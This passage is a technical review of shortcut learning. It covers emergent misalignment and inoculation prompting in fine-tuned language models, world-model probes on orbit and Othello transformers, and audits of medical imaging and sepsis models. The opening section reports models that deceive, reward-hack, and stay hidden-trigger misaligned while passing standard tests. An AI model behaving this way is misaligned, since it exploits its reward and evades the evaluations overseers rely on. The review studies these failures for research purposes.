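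However, some apparent misalignment may come from the way researchers measure it. Many studies ask fewer than ten questions and have a language model judge the answers, and a model that has simply become less capable may also get poor scores. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out items from the subject of the fine-tuning data. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

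Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible rate. For example, if a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 77% after, Δ is 0.425.

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

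The original eight questions from Betley and colleagues did not always detect the changes. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary between seeds.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model and protect it against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the corrected model became misaligned again after more risky advice. This is good evidence that the apparent recovery depended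 on answer length, but it does not refute emergent misalignment itself.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

If fine-tuning examples fit an unwanted rule, a developer can change the prompts so that the same answers fit a different rule. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model in the training prompts to behave in the unwanted way, then removes that instruction when people use the model.

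Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary prompts, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If, for example, the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction reduces the log loss for the choice of language from 6.9 to 0.1.

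Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. A network can therefore represent something close to the narrow rule, even though ordinary fine-tuning favours the broad one. The instruction had to describe the unwanted behaviour, since a similar prompt that did not mention it had no such effect.

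Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems. In one, they planted a shortcut in restaurant reviews: reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. They added instructions to the training prompts that told Llama 3 8B about this pattern, then reversed the pattern in the test. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

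In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

Instructions tended to work better when they produced more of the unwanted behaviour in the original model. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. This pattern could not be used to choose an instruction for Qwen-2-7B, which did not cheat under any of them before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, perhaps because the original models refused harmful requests.

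The method has other limits:

- The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance.
- Small changes in wording can matter. For a model that agreed with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond".
- Preliminary results suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to.

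Inoculation can also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including a prompt about writing code that asked for nothing malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and later fine-tuning on good behaviour. The models could pass standard tests, but when a trigger was present they were as broadly misaligned as models without any remedy.

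The training data help explain this, because they show the model misbehaving after one instruction but do not determine which other prompts should count as similar. The remedy resolves one ambiguity but leaves this one, and developers may not be able to list every possible trigger.

### What this means for frontier models

The CoinRun agent trained on levels in which one irrelevant feature always led to the reward. Frontier models train on far more varied data, and even a little variety helped a great deal in CoinRun. But the researchers already knew which feature to vary, because they had designed their test around the coin's position. The developers of a frontier model would have to find out which features of its training tasks always occur together.

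Most experiments on emergent misalignment also use unusual data, in which every example shows the same fault. Mixing in ordinary conversations may weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) did this when fine-tuning two models on three kinds of bad advice, and only one of the six combinations produced significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. The researchers attribute this result to the conversations, but a low rate on standard questions is only limited reassurance, because hidden triggers can still bring out misalignment, as *Conditional misalignment* showed.

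The training method also matters. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so an instruction to cheat also changes which answers it tries. Both papers mention concurrent work by Azarbal et al. that applied a version of inoculation to reinforcement learning with some success.

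The evidence closest to ordinary practice concerns reward hacking, which can arise in training without anyone writing bad examples. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking in production reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment. Developers who find that a model has learned to exploit its reward therefore have reason to test for broad changes in its behaviour, even if the exploit itself looks harmless.

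## Experiments: accurate prediction without the underlying law

A model that only makes forecasts can stay accurate without having learned the law that produces the data, so its mistake may never become visible in the way an agent's does when it runs past a coin. Johannes Kepler, for example, found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other kinds of motion. A neural network trained on planets' positions could learn something like Kepler's account, something like Newton's, or neither.

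### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

The transformer explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

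Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

If the transformer had learned this law, it should need few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Finally, they ran *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions.

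| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. The search method can work, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple learner given the true masses, positions and velocities.

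Vafa and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were random selections from one fine-tuned model's predictions on one test set, so a single function produced them all. More likely, no short formula describes that function, and the search found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the transformer had not learned to predict forces by Newton's law.

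### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a model might fail on it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which examines what a model tends to learn from small amounts of data. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a candidate account of the data, consisting of a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In a board game, the input could be the list of moves so far and the state the resulting board.
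2. She creates a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For example, she gives each board a random label of 0 or 1 and picks 100 labelled lists of moves.
3. She fine-tunes the pretrained model on this dataset and records its predictions for other inputs.
4. She repeats this with 100 datasets, starting from the same pretrained weights each time.
5. She compares the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

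If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction for an input x, the two scores are

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in the same state )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in different states )

Both scores are needed because a model that gives every input the same answer respects state perfectly but can't tell different states apart. No single prediction has to be correct, because the label of an unseen state is arbitrary.

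Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to position 2, so a model that learns in terms of position should give them the same label in every dataset. "Right, right" takes it to position 3. Random labels for positions 2 and 3 agree only half the time, so over many datasets the model should often label "right, right" differently from the other two sequences.

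Because planets' states are continuous, Vafa and colleagues made each output in the orbit experiment a weighted sum of six numbers describing the state. They then compared how much the transformer's predictions differed from one state to another with how much the predictions of a learner that received the state directly differed. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. A transformer trained on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses gave nearly the same result.

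### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on movement along a line with up to five positions (a *lattice*) and on Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. They trained each network to predict the next move. The scores below are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one move at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier moves.

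| Task and network | Top prediction is legal | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions, transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Five positions, LSTM | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, the transformer consistently scored lower than networks that carry a memory forward. This may be because a transformer can access the whole list of moves at each step, so it has less need to track the position.

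To find out what the networks were using instead of the state, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned some of them to draw the Othello board. Many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board, so the networks had often recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves. The probe also found that the Othello transformer was worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves (a score of 0.46) than boards that allowed different ones (0.63). Boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for predicting the next move, but not for a task such as counting the pieces.

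However, the probe's scores may not reliably indicate how well a network will learn other tasks. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, at least as high as the pretrained transformer's scores. But when both learned to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio and report the sizes of its correlations with accuracy on three tasks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but not their signs. Correlations recalculated from their published figures for ten networks are the same size but negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. An untrained network with an extreme ratio contributes a lot to these correlations, but they remain negative without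 it. The evidence that the networks group boards by their legal moves does not depend on this ratio.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the orbit transformer had not learned about forces. They first blamed the 7,000 bins. Training starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the learned numbers had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly will have trouble calculating the distances that gravity depends on.

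Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler data, with one planet per star, and made three changes:

- They used continuous coordinates instead of bins, so the network did not have to learn which positions were close together.
- They added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network continued from its own predictions, and planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
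- They varied the context, which is the number of earlier positions the network can see.

The last change comes from the form of Newton's laws. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is a short time step, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a Δt²

A network given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict the third, while one given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

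Liu and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what each network had learned. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, without changing the network.

| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's size and orientation | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

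Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. The networks trained on the same task and the same kind of orbits, so their structure determined what each one learned. A developer choosing between them by forecasting error would have picked the network that encoded the ellipse.

Fitting an ellipse to past positions would be a sensible choice for someone who only wants to forecast such orbits. A curve through 100 positions averages out many errors, while a prediction from two positions is directly affected by an error in either one. But the ellipse would be the wrong model to use when another large body passes by. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

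One reason to doubt this is that Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the force on a planet depended only on where it was. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2, the positions (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0) are followed by (0.980, 0.199). If the star were twice as heavy, the same two positions would be followed by about (0.940, 0.199). A network that sees only two positions cannot tell these cases apart, so it cannot have learned how force depends on the star's mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses, so a network that saw only two positions could not have solved their version of the problem.

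### Fine-tuning and linear probes can disagree

Vafa and colleagues tested what a transformer learns when fine-tuned, while Liu and colleagues tested what they could read from networks without changing them. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several methods on 50 shifted tests.

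| How the force was predicted | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The network therefore contained a good deal of information about force that was not obvious from the positions. Fine-tuning weakened the network's internal representation of the planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

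This could explain the poor forces for our solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of many masses in that experiment. The linear probe's forces were also off by 24.5% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained 1/r² plus an unexplained term. Internò and colleagues call it an approximation.

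Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks made poor forecasts, and linear probes for the gas's energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. The network had presumably learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

Both sets of results could be right, because a network can contain information about force without using it when it learns a new task. The planned use determines which results matter. For a developer who intends to fine-tune a model, its behaviour after fine-tuning matters most, even if a probe finds the right quantity beforehand.

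The probe result may not hold for every network of this kind. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers with 7,000 bins on 100,000 orbits. For four modified versions, linear probes for acceleration did barely better than always answering zero, with about 99% of the error. These results do not directly contradict those of Internò and colleagues, because the networks were trained on far fewer orbits and the paper does not report this test for the unmodified transformer.

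### Better forecasts and better forces

Christou and colleagues also compared their networks' forecasting accuracy with how well the networks learned forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. The forecast error is an average squared distance, with distances measured in AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The force score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, so a perfect score is 1.

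| Version of the transformer | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Predicts movement relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| The same, with extra training on how its internal state changes over time | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Predicts movement from the distances and relative motion between bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The best forecaster had the least accurate force directions of these four. The force scores come from a single pretraining run and vary widely between orbits, so the exact order may not be reliable. But as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, better forecasts did not reliably come with more accurate forces.

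All the training systems had one planet, and the best forecaster also failed badly when tested on systems with four. Its average squared error was about 50,000 AU², compared with 97 AU² for assuming that the planets stayed still and 104 AU² for the version that predicts movement relative to the star.

### When nobody knows the law

These experiments use small networks and simulated worlds with known rules. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values measured force, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

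Both main experiments also relied on already knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they knew the form of Newton's laws, and they acknowledge that a linear probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. The inductive bias probe needs a list of states in advance. Scientists who hope a network will discover an unknown law don't know the law's form and don't have a list of states.

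In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu argues that when a network has only one task, several accounts will often predict equally well. He suggests training on more varied problems, such as chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse would fail. He also suggests restricting some parts of a network to recent positions, while other parts keep the longer context that good forecasts need.

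Researchers can also expose a bad model when they know only part of a law. For instance, if they know that a system conserves energy, they can check whether the model's predictions conserve it too, even without knowing all of the system's equations. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) applied this check to a neural simulator of moving objects. Within each simulated path, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true one. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy should barely vary, but the check still detects a fault that a comparison of positions could miss.

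## Audits: medical models outside the place they were built

Doctors can test a model at another hospital by comparing its outputs with the diagnoses there, though they rarely have a law like the conservation of energy to check it against. Much of the evidence about shortcuts in models meant for real use comes from such audits.

Models trained on hospital data can easily learn shortcuts. Labels usually come from clinical practice, such as a radiologist's report, a billing code or an order for antibiotics, so they reflect what doctors suspected and did as well as what was wrong with the patient. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, their procedures and the patients they treat. If the sickest patients go to one scanner, any trace that the scanner leaves in its images will help a model predict illness.

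### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) carried out one of the first large audits in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. They then trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia.

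| Source of training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

When Zech and colleagues scored the network trained on both hospitals on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It looks by far the best on the combined test because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that test came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other images came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

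Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

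These tests show that the information is in the image, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. To find out whether one does, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
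|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals differed, the better the networks scored on new patients from those hospitals, and the further their Indiana scores fell below that. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. For the balanced dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819. The rise in the middle column is stronger evidence than the Indiana scores that the networks used the hospital's identity.

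Splitting a score by hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, is a simple form of *subgroup analysis*. It works only if someone has recorded the group that matters. The researchers noticed the visual differences between the two departments' X-rays only when they looked through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 and the limits of saliency maps

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice by combining the 112,120 NIH images with 408 COVID-19 images that a public repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same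 sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, 1,596 from patients with COVID-19 and 96,270 from patients without it. These networks also did well on images from the same sources and poorly on images from elsewhere, even though both groups of patients came from one region. The two groups' images still came from different periods and sets of hospitals.

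To see what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the markers radiographers use to indicate the patient's left or right side.

To test the cause suggested by a map like this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The networks' estimated odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the kind of marker common among infected patients, and fell in the opposite case. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

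A saliency map has nothing useful to highlight when a shortcut affects every region of an image equally, as scanner noise or compression can. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Maps also show only a location, so someone still has to work out what the network uses there. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends running several explanation methods with different settings and looking for agreement, because the results depend on context and may not reflect a stable mechanism.

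Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The result does not rule out other shortcuts in those three datasets, such as text or the patient's position.

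### Hiding the part of the image that matters

If a model can still diagnose a disease when the relevant organ is covered, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues applied this test to five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained separate networks on whole images, on images with only the lungs visible, and on images with the lungs covered. Because a mask that follows the lungs still reveals their shape, they also made versions with a rectangular mask.

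Covering the lungs reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. For fluid around the lungs, the networks had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of image. For pneumonia, the lowest AUC was 0.74, when a rectangle covered the lungs. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached an AUC of 0.60 on pneumonia, so these three facts alone do not explain the networks' performance.

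Some of the remaining information could be medically relevant. For example, an enlarged heart can still be visible when only the lungs are covered. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read 75 images with various masks. In the images without the lungs, he found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The test was small and had one reader, and a network might detect medical signs that he could not, but the result makes a medical explanation less likely.

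Networks trained on whole images also did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. That comparison is harder to interpret because these networks had never seen images with large black areas, and this unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop in performance.

The same test on eye photographs seemed to find no problem. The researchers trained networks on Chákṣu, a dataset of 1,345 photographs from three cameras, to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the *optic disc*, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the paler cup at its centre.

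| What the photographs showed in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and little or no better than chance without it, as expected if they had learned to recognise glaucoma. But the networks trained on the disc alone had apparently learned that a larger disc means glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs only, even the smallest enlargement raised these networks' AUC to 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease, and it varies between populations, so this rule could cause more errors in some groups of patients.

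Masking did not reveal the shortcut because the shortcut was inside the region that doctors consider relevant. A saliency map would not reveal it either, because the map would highlight the disc whether a network used the disc's size or the ratio of cup to disc. An external test also failed to reveal it, because the networks trained on whole photographs had an AUC of 0.65 on 18,000 photographs from another dataset, close to their original 0.68.

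It is less certain that those whole-photograph networks use disc size, because the researchers enlarged the visible area only for networks trained on masked photographs. In those photographs, the mask's outline makes disc size especially obvious.

### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

An external test does not reveal shortcuts that also work in the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test. The researchers infer from several experiments that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they did not measure the share directly.

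Medical practice can create shortcuts of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet been treated.

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported a similar problem with ink around skin lesions, which D'Amour and colleagues used as an example of a flawed training task. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021), markings on nearby skin led the network to rate several harmless moles as more dangerous, which significantly reduced its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly identifies). Doctors elsewhere may also mark the moles that worry them, so a test at another clinic might not reveal the problem.

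Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied a shortcut that comes from surgeons' skill. Their model marks where it is safe or dangerous to cut in images of keyhole gallbladder removal. The dataset is varied, with 2,627 images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, but experienced surgeons everywhere tend to put their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it.

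The researchers looked for pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. A model that recognises anatomy should mark almost the same zones in both frames. For each type of zone, they measured the overlap between the two predictions, A and B, with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area in both A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

The score is 1 for identical zones and 0 for zones that do not overlap. The researchers averaged it over 50 pairs of frames from each of 23 short videos. To weaken the shortcut, they also trained models on images with instruments pasted at random positions.

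| Training method | Average score | Lowest score for a video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One instrument pasted in | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two instruments pasted in | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Two black instrument shapes pasted in | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.872 | 0.667 |

Pasting in two instruments made the model more consistent in 19 of the 23 videos. Pasting in black shapes instead barely helped, so the benefit does not come simply from covering part of the image. Last-layer retraining, which worked well on Waterbirds, did not help.

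A model can be consistent and still wrong, so Protserov and colleagues also compared the predicted zones with experts' annotations. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. This suggests the model could work without the shortcut, but the test images also came from operations in which the instruments tended to be in the safe zone. The researchers have not yet tested the model on less experienced surgeons, who would need its advice most and might put an instrument in the wrong place.

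To test the effect of lighting, they added a simulated bright spot inside the predicted safe zone. On average, 5% of the pixels that the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Training with similar bright spots reduced this to 1.5%. The improvement may be smaller in a real operation, because the test used the same kind of simulated light as the training.

### What newer image encoders retain

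Multimodal models, which process images and text, usually use an *encoder* to turn each image into a list of numbers. If that list contains information about a patient's sex or race, every diagnostic model built on the encoder could use it as a shortcut. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in seven encoders, including MedSigLIP, which was developed for medical images and text.

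Researchers applied 13 methods for detecting shortcuts to about 2,000 chest X-rays from one dataset and 1,500 from another. Three were unreliable because they always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, three to five detected the patient's sex in the first dataset and two or three in the second. MedSigLIP gave broadly the same result as encoders trained on images alone.

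The methods disagree, so this is fairly weak evidence, and a diagnostic model may not use the information anyway. Testing a complete multimodal model would require changing the suspected cue and checking whether the model's diagnosis changes.

### Epic's sepsis model

Audits of models that use medical records face similar problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

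Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

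Part of the dispute was about how sepsis cases were labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that his team defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the extra blood tests in the kidney experiment, these orders can reveal that a doctor already suspects the illness, and by then a warning is of little use.

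In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

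| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alarm (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alarm who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It did nearly as well, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its predictions therefore did more than reflect what doctors already suspected.

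However, all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients. The results measure how well a locally adapted model works on later patients, not how well the original would work in a new place. The last row of the table covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that period, so the AUC covers only the remaining patients.

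Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. The AUCs in the table use one result per visit, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the same version in 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

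### What a drop at a new hospital can mean

A model that does worse at a new hospital may have relied on a shortcut, but the new hospital may also have harder cases. Khang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a method that is right in 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If 90% of cases are easy, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. At a hospital where only 10% are easy, it would be 54.5%, although its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged. This may have happened with Epic's revised model, which did worse at the two sites with only specialist centres. More patients at those sites developed sepsis after admission, and such cases are harder to predict.

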